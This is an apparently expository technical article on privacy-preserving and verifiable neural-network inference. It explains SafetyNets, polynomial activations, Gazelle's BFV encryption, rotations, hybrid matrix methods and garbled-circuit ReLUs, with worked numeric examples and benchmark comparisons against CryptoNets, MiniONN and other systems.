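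The formula agrees well with the maxima that Ghodsi and colleagues observed on MNIST-Back-Rand. When α and β are both 4, both 16 or both 64, dividing the largest value in the network by α⁴β⁷ gives 95, 74 and 76 respectively. The network's unscaled values are therefore modest, and nearly all the growth comes from the scaling.

The labels α and β were probably swapped in the published table. Doubling β should multiply the largest value by 2⁷ = 128 and doubling α by 2⁴ = 16, but the table shows the reverse. Raising the scale labelled α from 4 to 16 cuts the error from 18.8% to 4.2%, while raising the one labelled β from 4 to 64 only cuts it to 18.5%. If the labels were swapped, these results mean that the weights need to be precise but the pixels can stay coarse. The swap would not affect the paper's choice of 16 for both scales.

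SafetyNets also can't divide when pooling, so it has to sum the values in each window instead of averaging them. Averaging would keep the values small, but the sum over a 2 × 2 window can be four times as large.

### Polynomial activations in deep networks

Deep networks of squaring layers are hard to train even in floating-point arithmetic, where there is no field to overflow, because repeated squaring can produce huge values. Squaring 3 five times gives 3^32, about 1.9 × 10^15. Garimella, Jha and Reagen (2021) named this the escaping activation problem in *Sisyphus*, where they tried several ways of replacing every ReLU in a network with a low-degree polynomial. On MNIST, squaring did slightly better than ReLU in networks of two and five layers, which fits the SafetyNets results. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, an 11-layer network lost eight points of accuracy,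 even though they had trained it one layer at a time to imitate a working ReLU network. Networks of 16 and 18 layers didn't train at all with this method.

Garimella and colleagues then forced each layer's inputs into a fixed range. This made training stable, but some values still fell outside the range when the trained network processed new images, because the range was based on estimates of the minimum and maximum. Guaranteeing the range requires a true maximum function, and they point out that such a function could be used to compute ReLU directly.

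Part of the lost accuracy is due to the choice of polynomial. Squaring gives −2 and 2 the same output, while ReLU gives 0 and 2. Ali, So and Avestimehr (2020), in *On Polynomial Approximations for Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable ReLU Networks*, looked for a better quadratic with integer coefficients, as finite fields require. They proved that polynomials with integer coefficients cannot approximate ReLU arbitrarily well between −1 and 1, because their values at those two points are always both even or both odd, while ReLU's are 0 and 1. Doubling ReLU changes its values to 0 and 2, which avoids the problem. The quadratic that matches doubled ReLU at −1, 0 and 1 is x² + x. On CIFAR-10, in a network with seven activation layers, this function recovered most of the accuracy lost by squaring.

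In SafetyNets the change would add almost no computation. The client would use equation 7 with Z² + cZ in place of Z², where c accounts for the scaling, and the round polynomials would still be cubic. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a network with nine activation layers reached 55.4% accuracy with the new function, compared with 64.2% for ReLU and 46.0% for squaring. Ali and colleagues didn't test larger networks, because of exploding gradients and the size of the field they would have needed.

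Later work largely solved the training problem. *Fast and Private Inference of Deep Neural Networks by Co-designing Activation Functions* (Diaa, Fenaux and colleagues, 2023) fitted a polynomial of degree four to ReLU between −5 and 5 and added a penalty to the training objective that rises steeply when an input leaves the desired range. It also clipped out-of-range inputs during training. The finished network runs without clipping and remained stable with 110 layers. *A Training Framework for Optimal and Stable Training of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Al Hossain and Rahman, 2025) used a similar penalty and got good results from quadratics in ResNet-18, the 18-layer network that had failed to train in *Sisyphus*.

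Khalfaoui-Hassani and Kesselheim (2025), in *Polynomial, trigonometric, and tropical activations*, used no penalty. They had the network learn the coefficients of a cubic activation and chose the starting values so that signals neither grow nor shrink from layer to layer. They compared it with GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU.

| Source | Network and data | Polynomial | Accuracy | With ReLU or GELU |
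|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garimella and colleagues | VGG11, CIFAR-10 | x² | 82.2% | 90.5% |
| Ali and colleagues | Seven activation layers, CIFAR-10 | x² | 77.4% | 84.6% |
| Ali and colleagues | Seven activation layers, CIFAR-10 | x² + x | 83.0% | 84.6% |
| Diaa and colleagues | ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | degree 4 | 91.4% | 92.8% |
| Diaa and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | degree 4 | 77.7% | 80.8% |
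| Al Hossain and Rahman | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | degree 2 | 89% | 91% |
| Khalfaoui-Hassani and Kesselheim | ConvNeXt-T, ImageNet | degree 3 | 82.2% | 82.1% |

The cubic also worked in GPT-2, a small language model, where it lowered perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 19.3 to 18.8. That experiment changed only the activation function, but a Transformer also contains softmax and normalisation steps, which involve division and square roots. *Power-Softmax* (2024) describes language models in which polynomials replace these steps as well.

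None of this makes SafetyNets usable for deep networks, because it doesn't rescale its numbers after multiplying them. Floating-point arithmetic does so automatically, and Diaa and colleagues truncate their numbers after each multiplication. In SafetyNets, each squaring layer doubles the length of the numbers, so a network with a hundred such layers would double it a hundred times. A proof system could rescale if it could check remainders and ranges, but range checks would also let it test whether a number is negative, so it could use ReLU without replacing it.

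*Sable* (2026) takes roughly that route. It applies sum-check to language models whose weights are public, as they are in SafetyNets, and proves the model's quantized arithmetic bit for bit, including its shifts and lookup tables. The paper describes the result as an auditor's proof, meant for a client or auditor who has the resources to verify it.

### The reviewers' objections

Three reviewers assessed the paper by Ghodsi and colleagues for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published it, and two were favourable. One of these two asked whether the results would carry over to CIFAR-10 or ImageNet and to much larger networks. *Sisyphus* later reported discouraging results on this question for plain squaring. The other favourable reviewer asked for the accuracy without scaling and rounding alongside the rounded figures, but the published table does not include it.

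The third reviewer placed the paper below the conference's bar, partly for lack of novelty. SafetyNets relies mainly on Thaler's proof for matrix products, and the reviewer considered its main technical contribution to be the observation that running such a network on a batch consists of matrix products and squarings. That is a fair description of the mathematics, but the paper also contributed a way to find scales and primes with which a trained network still works. The reviewer also objected to the narrow class of networks, but granted that the class did well on the tasks in the paper.

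In SafetyNets, the client already has the network and wants to know whether the server used it on her inputs. The objection that the reviewer considered most important misunderstands this goal. The reviewer thought the server was meant to prove that it had *trained* the network correctly, and replied that clients should only care whether the network is accurate. The server could simply send the trained network, and the client could test it on a small random sample of labelled examples. That test would measure the network's accuracy, but it wouldn't show whether the server used the network on the client's inputs.

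After the server has sent its results, a client who has the network can still check them by running the network herself on a random sample of the batch. She could recompute about 25 of 2,048 recordings in the time it takes to check a SafetyNets proof. If the server used a network that needs less computation for the whole batch, she would almost certainly notice at the first comparison. If it did so for a tenth of the recordings, she would notice with a probability of about 93%. This check doesn't require a proof or quadratic activations, and it works with any network whose results she can reproduce exactly.

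SafetyNets therefore offers little more than a spot check against a lazy provider. It is more useful against an attacker who changes a single result, for example to get an intruder past a face-recognition check. Checking 25 samples would catch a single altered result among 2,048 about 1.2% of the time, while the proof would catch it almost always.

### Integrity compared with privacy

Ghodsi and colleagues conclude that integrity appears to be more achievable in practice than privacy. They base this on a comparison with *CryptoNets* (Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues, 2016), which ran a network on homomorphically encrypted digits. For a batch of 4,096 digits, they put the client's time at about 600 seconds with CryptoNets, mostly for encryption, and less than 10 seconds with SafetyNets. They call the comparison rough because they took the CryptoNets figure from published data for a similar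 network.

CryptoNets has the same restrictions on networks as SafetyNets, so the choice of network doesn't explain the gap. A more serious difference is that the SafetyNets client has the weights, which makes its problem easier. It could get both integrity and privacy by running the network itself, whereas a CryptoNets client lacks the weights and needs the server to get any answer at all.

The computation needed for privacy and for integrity has also changed since 2017. Gazelle, published in 2018, classifies a single hidden digit in a fraction of a second. Proving integrity came to require much more computation when the network was an ordinary one with secret weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a test of zkLLM, a zero-knowledge proof system for language models, on the seven-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B. The proof took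 388.3 seconds to produce and 2.36 seconds to check.

Privacy can also have low overhead when the weights are public. *Maverick* (2026) describes a protocol for open models of up to 400 billion parameters. The client masks her input with pseudorandom numbers, sends the server only the linear operations and verifies the results. The reported overhead for the server is negligible. Much of the gap that Ghodsi and colleagues saw in 2017 may therefore have come from who held the weights.

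## How Gazelle classifies an encrypted image

In Gazelle, the client encrypts her image, and the server computes the first linear layer on the encrypted pixels. The server can't compute ReLU this way, so the two parties compute it together with a *garbled circuit*, an encrypted Boolean circuit that they evaluate once without seeing each other's inputs. Between these steps, each party holds only a *secret share* of every value, one of two random-looking numbers that together determine it. After each ReLU, the client encrypts her share of the result for the next linear layer, and the cycle repeats until the last layer.

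### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

Gazelle encrypts data with BFV, a scheme named after the cryptographers Brakerski, Fan and Vercauteren. In a toy version with single numbers, messages are integers modulo p = 97 and ciphertexts are integers modulo q = 9,700. To encrypt 12, the client multiplies it by q/p = 100 and adds a small random error, the *noise*. With a noise of 3, she gets 1,203. She then picks a random number a, adds a · s, where s is her secret key, and sends the sum together with a. To decrypt, she subtracts a · s to get 1,203, divides by 100 and rounds to 12.

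Without the noise, anyone who knew a few of the messages could find the key s by solving linear equations. The real scheme also replaces a and s with polynomials that have thousands of coefficients. Recovering the key then means solving a problem called ring learning with errors (Ring-LWE), for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm on ordinary computers.

The server can add two such ciphertexts without decrypting them. If a second ciphertext contains 5 with a noise of −2, its hidden number is 498. The two hidden numbers add up to 1,701, which decrypts to 17. The server can also multiply a ciphertext by a number it knows. Multiplying the first ciphertext by 4 turns 1,203 into 4,812, which decrypts to 48. In both cases the server applies the same operation to the random numbers a, so that the client can still remove the part that depends on her key.

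Multiplication also multiplies the noise, which has grown from 3 to 12. If the server had multiplied by 20 instead, the noise would be 60 and the hidden number 24,060, or 4,660 modulo 9,700. This decrypts to 47, but the correct answer is 46 (12 × 20 modulo 97). Decryption is reliable only while the noise stays below q/(2p), which is 50 in this example.

A scheme with these two operations is *additively homomorphic*. More powerful schemes can also multiply two ciphertexts, but a linear layer doesn't need this because the server knows the weights and only the inputs are encrypted.

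### Slots and rotations

Gazelle uses *packed* encryption, in which one ciphertext holds a vector of 2,048 numbers, each in its own *slot*. The numbers are the values of a polynomial at 2,048 fixed points of the finite field. Adding or multiplying polynomials adds or multiplies their values at every point, so a single operation acts on all the slots at once. The older, additively homomorphic Paillier scheme needs a multiplication modulo a 3,072-bit number for each addition and cannot move numbers between slots.

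Each output of a layer is a sum over many inputs, which sit in different slots, so the numbers have to be moved. The third operation rotates the numbers through the slots, for example turning (5, 6, 7, 8) into (6, 7, 8, 5). Juvekar and colleagues measured all three operations.

| Operation on 2,048 slots | Time | Effect on the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Add two ciphertexts | 5 microseconds | The two noises add up |
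| Multiply by a known vector | 10 microseconds | The noise grows by a large factor |
| Rotate | 268 microseconds | The noise grows by a fixed amount |

A rotation takes so long because it changes the key. To reorder the slots, the server substitutes a power of x for x in the ciphertext's polynomials. This produces a valid ciphertext, but under a key changed by the same substitution. The server must then convert it back to the original key, using extra key material the client sent beforehand. Converting it directly would add far too much noise, so the server first splits the 60-bit coefficients into smaller pieces and converts each piece separately.

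The cutting requires the polynomial's coefficients, whereas addition and multiplication use its values. The server must therefore convert between the two forms with a number-theoretic transform, the finite-field version of the Fourier transform, and needs one transform for every piece. Using smaller pieces reduces the noise but increases the work. A rotation adds about 29 bits of noise with three pieces and about 15 bits with twelve.

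Multiplication needs a similar trick. It increases the noise by a factor that depends on the coefficients of the polynomial that encodes the weights, and these can be almost as large as p even if every weight is 0 or 1. In the worst case the factor is p√n, or about 47 million, where n is the number of slots. Gazelle usually splits each coefficient into two 10-bit halves, which reduces the factor for each half to about 46,000. This requires the client to send two ciphertexts, one of her vector and one of 2^10 times her vector.

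### The parameters and their security

The plaintext modulus p has about 20 bits, and the ciphertext modulus q has 60. The noise may therefore grow to q/(2p), or about 2^39, before decryption fails. A 60-bit number fits into a 64-bit machine word and leaves room for several additions before the processor has to reduce the result modulo q. Juvekar and colleagues chose a prime just below 2^60 that lets the processor reduce numbers without division, which made rotations 6.5 times as fast. A ciphertext consists of two polynomials with 2,048 coefficients each and takes up 32 kilobytes, about six times the size of the numbers it encrypts.

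More slots make the encryption harder to break but slow each rotation. Juvekar and colleagues therefore chose the smallest power of two they believed would give 128-bit security, meaning the best known attack should take at least 2^128 operations.

By current estimates, Gazelle's parameters miss this target. A larger q makes the scheme easier to attack if the noise stays the same, and *Security Guidelines for Implementing Homomorphic Encryption* (Bossuat, Cammarota et al., 2024) lists the largest safe q for each polynomial size. For 2,048 coefficients and 128-bit security, the limit is 53 or 55 bits, depending on how the client draws her secret key. The limits that the HomomorphicEncryption.org community adopted in 2018, the year Gazelle was published, were slightly higher, at 54 to 56 bits. Both sets of limits assume noise with a standard deviation of about 3.2. Gazelle's is 4, which raises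 the limit by only a third of a bit.

Extrapolating from the limits for 128-bit and 192-bit security suggests that Gazelle's parameters provide about 112 to 116 bits. This is less than 128 bits, but an attack requiring 2^112 operations is still far out of reach. A 53-bit q would restore 128-bit security but leave seven fewer bits for noise. With 4,096 slots, q could have up to 106 bits, but each ciphertext would be at least twice as large.

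In November 2026 Anthropic reported a quantum algorithm for some versions of Ring-LWE whose running time grows much more slowly with problem size than that of earlier attacks. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers. The new algorithm would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks to break the current US standards for lattice-based cryptography. The statement doesn't cover homomorphic encryption, but the result matters for medical images because a server can store a ciphertext for decades and wait for a better attack.

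### Multiplying a matrix by an encrypted vector

A fully connected layer multiplies the server's matrix by the client's encrypted vector. With the matrix W = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and the input (5, 6) from the SafetyNets example, the product is (17, 39).

The naive method handles one row at a time. The server multiplies the encrypted (5, 6) by the first row, (1, 2), and gets (5, 12). It rotates this to (12, 5) and adds the two vectors, which puts the sum 17 in the first slot. The second row gives (15, 24) and then 39. With 1,024 inputs, ten rotations are enough for each row, because each rotation and addition halves the number of partial sums.

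Each row produces its own ciphertext, so a layer with 128 outputs would return 128 ciphertexts, or 4 megabytes, to deliver 128 numbers. The server could merge them by multiplying each by a vector that is zero except in one slot and then moving the results into different slots. However, this second multiplication adds so much noise that q would have to be too large to fit in a machine word.

Halevi and Shoup's *diagonal method* avoids the problem by arranging the weights differently. The diagonals of W are (1, 4) and, wrapping around at the edge, (2, 3). The server multiplies the first by the input and the second by the rotated input:

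(1, 4) · (5, 6) = (5, 24)

(2, 3) · (6, 5) = (12, 15)

The sum is (17, 39), with both outputs in one ciphertext. This works because each weight on a diagonal contributes to a different output, so the numbers the server needs to add are always in the same slot of different ciphertexts.

With n inputs there are n diagonals and n − 1 rotations, even if the layer has few outputs. Juvekar and colleagues therefore combined the two methods. Their *hybrid method* lets each diagonal of a wide matrix wrap around from the bottom row to the top until it reaches the last column. For example, the matrix [[1, 2, 3, 4], [5, 6, 7, 8]] has two extended diagonals, (1, 6, 3, 8) and (2, 7, 4, 5). With the input (1, 0, 2, 1), the server computes

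(1, 6, 3, 8) · (1, 0, 2, 1) = (1, 0, 6, 8)

(2, 7, 4, 5) · (0, 2, 1, 1) = (0, 14, 4, 5)

and adds them to get (1, 14, 10, 13). The first and third slots each hold part of the first output, and the second and fourth hold parts of the second output. Rotating by two places and adding gives 11 and 27, which are the correct results. This takes two rotations, compared with three for the diagonal method and four for the naive one.

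The difference is much larger for a layer with 1,024 inputs and 128 outputs. Two copies of the input fit into the 2,048 slots, so each multiplication in the hybrid method covers two of the 128 extended diagonals.

| Method | Rotations | Multiplications by a known vector | Ciphertexts returned | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1,280 | 128 | 128 | 880 ms |
| Diagonal | 1,023 | 1,024 | 1 | 192 ms |
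| Hybrid | 67 | 64 | 1 | 16 ms |

The counts for the diagonal method come from the paper's formulas. The published benchmark lists 1,024 more rotations and twice as many multiplications. This is probably a mistake, because the measured times are almost exactly proportional to the number of inputs, as the formulas predict. The hybrid method has no advantage for a layer with a single output. With 2,048 inputs, both it and the naive method need 11 rotations and take about 8 milliseconds.

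Gazelle's slots form two rows of 1,024. The server can rotate both rows together or swap them, but it can't rotate all 2,048 slots in a single circle, so Juvekar and colleagues adapted the extended diagonals to fit this pattern.

### Hoisting and convolutions

The diagonal method needs almost as many rotations as the naive one but is more than four times as fast, partly because of *hoisting*, another technique from Halevi and Shoup. When the server rotates the same ciphertext by many different amounts, it has to cut the coefficients into pieces only once. With three pieces, this step takes 231 of the 268 microseconds of an ordinary rotation, and each rotation then takes another 35 microseconds. Hoisting therefore reduces the time for the hybrid method's 63 input rotations from about 17 milliseconds to 2.4. The naive method can't benefit because it rotates a different ciphertext each time.

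Rotating before multiplying produces more noise, because the multiplication also amplifies the noise from the rotation. Juvekar and colleagues accepted the extra noise to get a single output ciphertext.

Convolutions also require many rotations of the same input. The client puts the pixels into the slots row by row. For a 3 × 3 filter, the server makes eight rotated copies, each of which moves a different neighbour of every pixel into that pixel's slot. It multiplies the original and each copy by the matching filter weight, then adds the nine results to get the convolution for every pixel at once.

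At the edge of the image, rotation brings in the wrong pixels. For instance, the left neighbour of the first pixel in a row would be the last pixel of the row above. In *packed convolution*, the server sets the weight to zero in every slot where a rotated copy contains a wrong pixel. Surrounding the image with zeros before encrypting it also works, but with a 5 × 5 filter this increases a 28 × 28 image from 784 slots to 1,024 and tells the client the size of the filter.

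Inner layers of a network have many channels, each of which is a separate image. Eight channels of 16 × 16 pixels fit into one ciphertext, and the server combines them with the diagonal method, treating each channel like a single number. A layer with 128 input channels, 128 output channels and 3 × 3 filters took 704 milliseconds. It involves 37.7 million multiplications, so each took about 19 nanoseconds, compared with about 124 in the fully connected layer above. The convolution takes less time per multiplication because many filters can share each rotated copy.

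### From ciphertext to shares and back

After the linear layer, the server holds an encryption of the vector x that goes into the ReLU. Only the client can decrypt it, but she must not see x, because the values in hidden layers would reveal information about the weights. The server therefore adds a random mask r to the encrypted value in each slot and sends the result to the client. She decrypts it and gets x + r modulo p. For any x, the p possible masks give p different, equally likely sums, so she learns nothing about x.

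The client's share is now x + r and the server's share is −r. (The paper gives the server's share as r, but the two shares then wouldn't add up to x.) Neither party can compute ReLU on its share alone, since the sign of x depends on both. They feed their shares into a circuit that does three things:

1. It subtracts r and reduces the result modulo p, which recovers x.
2. It compares x with p/2. Numbers above p/2 stand for negative values, so the circuit replaces them with zero.
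3. It adds a second random mask r′ from the server and reduces modulo p again.

Only the client learns the output, ReLU(x) + r′, which she encrypts and sends to the server. The server subtracts r′ from the ciphertext to get an encryption of ReLU(x), the input to the next linear layer.

The table follows two values through these steps with p = 97, r = 30 and r′ = 50. Both columns use the same masks to keep the example short. A real server has to draw new masks for every slot, or the client could compare the masked values with each other.

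| Step | x = 12 | x = −5 |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the server's ciphertext | 12 | 92 |
| The client decrypts x + 30 | 42 | 25 |
| The circuit subtracts 30 | 12 | 92 |
| The circuit applies ReLU | 12 | 0 |
| The circuit adds 50 and the client learns the sum | 62 | 50 |
| The server subtracts 50 from the client's new ciphertext | 12 | 0 |

The client sees 42 and 62 in the first case and 25 and 50 in the second. She can't tell which of the two values was negative.

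The masks hide the message in a ciphertext but not its noise. In the toy example, multiplying by 4 raised the noise from 3 to 12, so a client who remembers the 3 can work out that the server's weight is 4. To prevent this, the full protocol splits decryption between the client and the garbled circuit. The server sends the client only a randomised version of the polynomial a, which she multiplies by her key. The garbled circuit then completes the decryption, so the noise never appears outside it.

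### Garbled circuits and oblivious transfer

The three steps of the ReLU circuit consist of additions, subtractions and comparisons, which logic gates such as AND and XOR can perform on the numbers' bits. Garbled circuits, which Andrew Yao introduced in the 1980s, let the two parties evaluate these gates without seeing the bits. One party encrypts ("garbles") the circuit and the other evaluates it. Since only the client should learn the output, it makes sense for the server to garble.

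For each wire in the circuit, the server picks two random 128-bit strings, called *labels*. One stands for 0 and the other for 1, and only the server knows which is which. Take an AND gate with input wires A and B and output wire C. The server encrypts C's labels in four ways:

| Labels needed to decrypt | Label inside |
|---|---|
| A's 0 and B's 0 | C's 0 |
| A's 0 and B's 1 | C's 0 |
| A's 1 and B's 0 | C's 0 |
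| A's 1 and B's 1 | C's 1 |

The server shuffles the four ciphertexts and sends them to the client. When she evaluates the gate, she has exactly one label for A and one for B, so she can decrypt only one of the four, which gives her one label for C. She doesn't know whether it stands for 0 or 1, but she can use it as an input for the next gate. For the circuit's output wires, the server sends her the bit that each label stands for, and she reads off her new share.

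To evaluate the circuit, the client needs one label for each input bit. The server sends her the labels for the bits of its own masks, which look random to her. Getting the labels for the bits of her share is harder. If she told the server which labels she needed, the server could work out her share and recover x. If the server sent both labels for each bit, she could evaluate the circuit on any share she liked and learn more than one output.

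*Oblivious transfer* solves this problem. The server offers two messages, and the client receives the one she chooses. The server doesn't find out which one she chose, and she learns nothing about the other. With a semi-honest client, ordinary public-key encryption is enough. She sends the server two public keys but has the private key for only one. The server encrypts the label for 0 with the first key and the label for 1 with the second, so she can decrypt only one label. The server can't tell which, because the keys look alike.

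A thousand ReLUs on 20-bit numbers require 20,000 such transfers, and doing each one with public-key operations would be slow. Gazelle uses a method by Ishai, Kilian, Nissim and Petrank that starts with a small number of public-key transfers and extends them to as many as needed using much faster operations, such as hashing.

The parties can use each garbled circuit only once. If the client received labels for two different inputs, she would have both labels for some of the wires and could mix them to evaluate the circuit on other inputs. The server therefore has to garble new circuits for every image, but it can do this in the offline phase because the circuits depend only on the network's structure.

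This explains most of the traffic that Juvekar and colleagues measured. They used a garbling technique called half-gates, in which an AND gate takes two 16-byte ciphertexts instead of four and an XOR gate takes none. The offline traffic was 5.43 kilobytes per ReLU, which corresponds to about 170 AND gates. Online, the labels for the server's two 20-bit masks take 640 bytes. Each of the client's 20 bits requires an oblivious transfer of about 48 bytes, or 960 bytes for all 20. The total is about 1.6 kilobytes, close to the 1.68 kilobytes measured.

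The conference paper gives an online time of 15 milliseconds for 1,000 ReLUs, down from 201 milliseconds in an earlier draft by Juvekar and colleagues. By the newer figure, a ReLU takes about 120 times as long as one multiplication in the matrix benchmark, down from 1,600 times by the draft's figure.

A network that uses squaring, like those in SafetyNets, doesn't need garbled circuits. If the client holds share c of x and the server holds share s, then x² = c² + 2cs + s². The client computes c² and the server computes s². For the middle term, the client sends an encryption of c, and the server multiplies it by 2s, adds a mask and returns the result. Squaring 2,048 values this way took 1.4 milliseconds in the online phase.

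### New encryption for every layer

The exchange with the client also solves the noise problem. With 10-bit pieces, one multiplication increases the noise about 46,000-fold, or by 15.5 bits. If the earlier rotations have added 15 bits of noise, the result has about 30 bits, which leaves some room for the additions below the 39-bit limit. Multiplying again by another layer's weights would raise the noise to about 46 bits, and decryption would fail.

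Gazelle performs this second multiplication on a new ciphertext. When the parties decrypt the masked result, rounding removes all the noise, just as it turned 1,203 into exactly 12. The client then encrypts her new share with fresh noise, so every linear layer starts with the full 39 bits. The ciphertext modulus therefore only has to be large enough for one layer, however many layers the network has.

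CryptoNets runs the whole network on encrypted data without the client's help, so it has no such reset. Its parameters must allow for all the layers together, and the computation needed for each operation rises steeply with the network's depth. A server can also refresh a ciphertext on its own by *bootstrapping*, which means running the decryption procedure on encrypted data. Fully homomorphic encryption relies on bootstrapping, but it takes far more computation than Gazelle's simple operations. Juvekar and colleagues describe Gazelle's exchange with the client as an interactive form of bootstrapping.

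In exchange, Gazelle needs two rounds of communication at each ReLU layer. The client sends an encrypted share and waits for the masked result, then requests her labels and waits again. She can't request the labels until she has her share. The circuit's depth doesn't add rounds, because the client evaluates all the gates on her own. Juvekar and colleagues chose garbled circuits for this reason over the Goldreich–Micali–Wigderson protocol, in which the number of rounds grows with the circuit's depth.

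With 50 ReLU layers and a round-trip delay of 100 milliseconds, these waits total ten seconds. A hash can replace the client's messages in SafetyNets but not in Gazelle, because moving from one layer to the next in Gazelle requires the client's secret key.

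## What Gazelle costs in time and traffic

Classifying one small colour photograph with Gazelle took 12.9 seconds, and the client and server exchanged 1,236 megabytes. Only about 5 megabytes of that were ciphertexts from the linear layers. The rest came from garbled circuits for ReLU, which the server has to make and send anew for every photograph.

### Single operations, setup and keys

Gazelle's encrypted arithmetic is fast. With the hybrid method, the server multiplies a 128 × 1024 matrix by an encrypted vector in 16 milliseconds. The client's share takes much less time. Juvekar and colleagues measured 186 microseconds to encrypt a vector of 2,048 numbers and 125 microseconds to decrypt one, although they ran the client on an Amazon server with four threads.

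These times don't include setup, when the server converts its weights into a form it can multiply with ciphertexts. This conversion takes 109 milliseconds for the matrix above and 3.3 seconds for the largest convolution in the benchmarks, but the server does it only once per network.

Each client also has to send the server a rotation key for each distance by which it will rotate her data. A key is 49 kilobytes if the server cuts coefficients into three pieces and 197 kilobytes if it cuts them into twelve. The matrix benchmark used nine pieces, so the hybrid method's 67 rotations would need about 10 megabytes of keys. The client can reuse these keys for later images. The published traffic for whole networks seems to exclude the keys, since the lowest total is only 0.5 megabytes.

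### CryptoNets and its batches

Juvekar and colleagues tested Gazelle on four networks for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10 photographs. They copied all five from earlier work, so the speedups don't come from choosing an easier network.

One of the digit networks comes from CryptoNets, which runs the whole network on encrypted data. A convolution turns the 784 pixels into 845 values, which the server squares. A linear layer reduces the squares to 100 values, the server squares those too, and a last layer produces ten scores.

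Gazelle puts the pixels of one image into the slots of a ciphertext. CryptoNets gives every pixel position its own ciphertext and uses the slots for different images, so 784 ciphertexts can hold 4,096 digits. CryptoNets needs no rotations because the numbers in a weighted sum are already in the same slot of different ciphertexts. To square a value, the server multiplies a ciphertext by itself, an operation Gazelle never uses. The client can disconnect after sending her ciphertexts and collect ten encrypted scores later.

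CryptoNets takes as long to classify a single digit as a full batch. It needed 297.5 seconds and 372.2 megabytes of traffic, or about 0.47 megabytes for each input pixel and each output score. Gazelle ran the same network in 0.03 seconds with 0.5 megabytes.

When all 4,096 slots in a CryptoNets batch are full, Gazelle is only about twice as fast. Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues report that CryptoNets makes about 59,000 predictions per hour, which is one full batch every 250 seconds, or 61 milliseconds per digit. Full batches also reduce CryptoNets' traffic to 91 kilobytes per digit, less than a fifth of Gazelle's. Liu, Juuti and colleagues point out in *Oblivious Neural Network Predictions via MiniONN transformations* that all the images in a batch must come from the same client, so CryptoNets could suit a clinic with thousands of stored images but not a patient with only one.

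Memory also limits CryptoNets to narrow networks. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 network produces 65,536 values, and their ciphertexts would take up about 31 gigabytes at 0.47 megabytes each. A deeper network would need larger ciphertexts.

*Comparison of Fully Homomorphic Encryption and Garbled Circuit Techniques* (Cheerla, Ben Othmane and Morozov, 2025) tested an extreme case of empty slots. The two-layer network had three inputs, so its homomorphic version used three of 8,192 slots. The homomorphic version took more than 20,000 times as long as the unencrypted network, while a version made entirely of garbled circuits took 161 times as long. Both parties ran on the same machine, so these figures include hardly any time for sending data.

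### MiniONN and the other two-party systems

MiniONN, a system by Liu and colleagues, moves the homomorphic encryption into the offline phase. The parties don't know the input yet, so they prepare each linear layer using a random vector instead.

Suppose a layer in MiniONN has the weights (1, 2) and the client picks the random vector (3, 10). The weighted sum is 23. The parties use homomorphic encryption to split it into two shares, for example 3 for the server and 20 for the client. When the real input (5, 6) arrives, the client subtracts her random vector and sends (2, −4). The server computes 1 · 2 + 2 · (−4) + 3 = −3. Adding the client's 20 gives 17, the correct result, without any encryption in the online phase. MiniONN then uses garbled circuits for ReLU, as Gazelle does.

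The other systems divide the work differently:

- SecureML, designed mainly for training, splits the data between two servers that must not collude.
- DeepSecure uses garbled circuits for the entire network, including the linear layers.
- Chameleon relies on a trusted third party to supply prepared random numbers.

| Network | System | Online time | Total time | Online traffic | Total traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
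| Digits, three fully connected layers, squaring | SecureML | 0.18 s | 4.88 s | not given | not given |
| | MiniONN | 0.14 s | 1.04 s | 12 MB | 15.8 MB |
| | Gazelle | 0.03 s | 0.03 s | 0.5 MB | 0.5 MB |
| Digits, CryptoNets' network, squaring | CryptoNets | not split | 297.5 s | not split | 372.2 MB |
| | MiniONN | 0.40 s | 1.28 s | 44 MB | 47.6 MB |
| | Gazelle | 0.03 s | 0.03 s | 0.5 MB | 0.5 MB |
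| Digits, one convolution, ReLU | DeepSecure | not split | 9.67 s | not split | 791 MB |
| | Chameleon | 1.36 s | 2.70 s | 5.1 MB | 12.9 MB |
| | Gazelle | 0.05 s | 0.20 s | 2.1 MB | 8.0 MB |
| Digits, two convolutions, ReLU and max pooling | MiniONN | 5.74 s | 9.32 s | 636.6 MB | 657.5 MB |
| | Gazelle | 0.33 s | 0.81 s | 22.5 MB | 70.0 MB |
| CIFAR-10, seven ReLU layers | MiniONN | 72 s | 544 s | 6,226 MB | 9,272 MB |
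| | Gazelle | 3.56 s | 12.9 s | 296 MB | 1,236 MB |

The Gazelle paper swaps MiniONN's total traffic figures for the first two networks. The table gives the correct totals, which are the sums of the offline and online figures.

The paper also gives conflicting figures for Gazelle's traffic on the CryptoNets network, 0.05 megabytes in the introduction and 0.5 in the results table. Both appear in an earlier draft by Juvekar and colleagues. The larger figure must be right, because one ciphertext in each direction already comes to 0.064 megabytes. The network has three linear layers and two squaring layers, and each layer takes three ciphertexts, for a total of 15, or about 0.48 megabytes.

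The abstract's claim that Gazelle is 20 to 30 times as fast as MiniONN and Chameleon refers to online time. In total time, Gazelle was about 12 times as fast as MiniONN on the largest digit network, 14 times as fast as Chameleon and 42 times as fast as MiniONN on CIFAR-10. Part of the speedup may be due to hardware, because the MiniONN figures come from the paper by Liu and colleagues, who used two Intel Core i5 machines.

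MiniONN sent about 36 kilobytes online for each ReLU in the CIFAR-10 network, compared with 1.7 for Gazelle. Gazelle sends its garbled circuits offline, but its online and offline traffic together is still only about 7 kilobytes per ReLU. One likely reason is that Gazelle's circuits work on 20-bit numbers, while MiniONN's use 37 bits.

### Where the traffic comes from

A Gazelle ciphertext takes up 16 bytes per value, while one ReLU adds about 7.1 kilobytes of traffic, more than 400 times as much. The CIFAR-10 network has 173,056 ReLUs, most of them in its first two layers. Multiplying the single-ReLU benchmarks by this number gives almost all of the measured time and traffic.

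| | Per ReLU | For 173,056 ReLUs | Measured for the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline traffic | 5.43 KB | 940 MB | 940 MB |
| Online traffic | 1.68 KB | 291 MB | 296 MB |
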